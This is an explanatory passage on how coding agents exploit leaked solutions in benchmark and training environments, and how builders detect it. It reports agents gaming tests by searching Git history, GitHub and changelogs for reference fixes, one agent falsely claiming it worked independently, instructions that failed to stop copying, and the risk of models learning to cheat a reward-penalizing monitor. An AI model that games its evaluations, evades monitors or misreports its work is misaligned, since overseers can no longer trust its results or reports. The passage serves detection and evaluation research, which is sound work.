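The agent's explanation is not reliable evidence either. In the Mako case, the agent falsely claimed to have worked independently. *K2-Horizon* describes the opposite problem in four runs, where the agents carried out the required procedure themselves and their dependence on leaked information was visible only in the logs.

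A builder who already has a list of revealing passages can search the output of the agent's commands for them. The builder can then count the runs in which the agent saw a passage, but can't tell whether it used the information. A change of plan is better evidence of use. If the agent intended to return an empty string, then saw the sentence about the header row and changed its code, the sentence probably influenced it.

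Recall from training can look the same, since a model that remembers the fix may also produce the right header row without explanation. Compagna identified recall from long copied comments, unusual phrases, typos, exact configuration names, and vulnerability identifiers that appeared in the original patch but not in the task. For example, in a task from the content management system Plone, the model reproduced the original fix's security comments and its lists of allowed and forbidden file types.

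These signs rule out an independent solution, but they don't always rule out a source in the image. The same identifier might appear in a later changelog or in a comment in an installed copy. The first check is whether the text appeared in any output before the model wrote it. If it didn't, the model probably recalled it. If it did, the model may have read it, remembered it, or recognised something it partly knew, as may have happened with the version number in the Django case.

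A run on the cleaned image helps to separate these possibilities. If the model still produces the same detail, it didn't need the document. A builder can also plant a detail that no model could remember. For example, the documentation in a test copy of *tidetable* could recommend `blank_station_table()`, a helper function that the real project never had. An agent that gives its own function that name must have taken it from the text. This would show that agents use such documents, but not how much they gain from them.

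Another way to test recall is to change the project's appearance. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a system that alters familiar surface features of a project without changing its behaviour, then grades the agent's solution against the original repository. Compagna suggests similar changes, such as renaming identifiers and rewriting comments. If a model does much worse on the altered version, familiarity with the original probably helped it, although unfamiliar names may also make the code harder to follow.

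### What happens when training rewards a lookup

Reinforcement learning rewards an agent as much for finding an existing fix as for writing its own, so the agent can learn to look for existing answers on other tasks too.

Adams and colleagues at the AI company Poolside found that their model Laguna M.1 was searching Git history for the reference solution to SWE-Bench Pro tasks, whose images still contained future commits. During a reinforcement learning run, the model's score on the benchmark had risen 20% over one weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no similar jump.

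After removing those commits, the team reviewed runs and found agents looking for solutions on GitHub, in web archives and in package indexes. One model version was especially prone to this, and instructing it not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

Nobody has reported a similar jump caused by changelogs or documentation. The reward doesn't depend on where an agent found the answer, so if these documents often turn failures into successes, training should also encourage agents to search for them. The effect would probably be weaker, because a release note rarely contains the whole fix and many tasks have no revealing text. It would also be harder to notice, since reading the documentation is a good habit in ordinary work. It would be harmful if the model learned to expect an answer in the documentation, because no document explains the fix for a bug that is still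 open.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that in training runs of a Qwen-Turbo model, agents retrieved some part of an existing solution in 4.32% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. This is only a correlation, since agents might retrieve solutions more often on certain kinds of task, but a higher pass rate can reinforce the behaviour even if it is rare at first.

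The team then trained the model with and without a monitor that checks each attempt for suspicious access to information and reduces the reward if it finds any. With this penalty, the share of attempts across three benchmarks that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

The ordinary pass rate, which combines the two groups, was about 69% without the monitor and 61% with it. Anyone who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. The figures may understate the monitored model's cheating, because the same monitor both penalized cheating and measured it. The model could have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so the team reviews new attempts after each stage of training and adds the patterns it finds to the monitor.

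When a model is trained on saved runs, those runs can be audited before training. *Sage-A1.5* describes storing an audit verdict with each run and using it to select training data. Wang and colleagues also exclude runs that cheated. Both approaches depend on recognising when an agent has looked up the fix. The patterns described in *The Verification Horizon* cover pull requests, upstream changes, commit hashes and repository metadata, so an agent that reads a leftover changelog entry could still receive the full reward.
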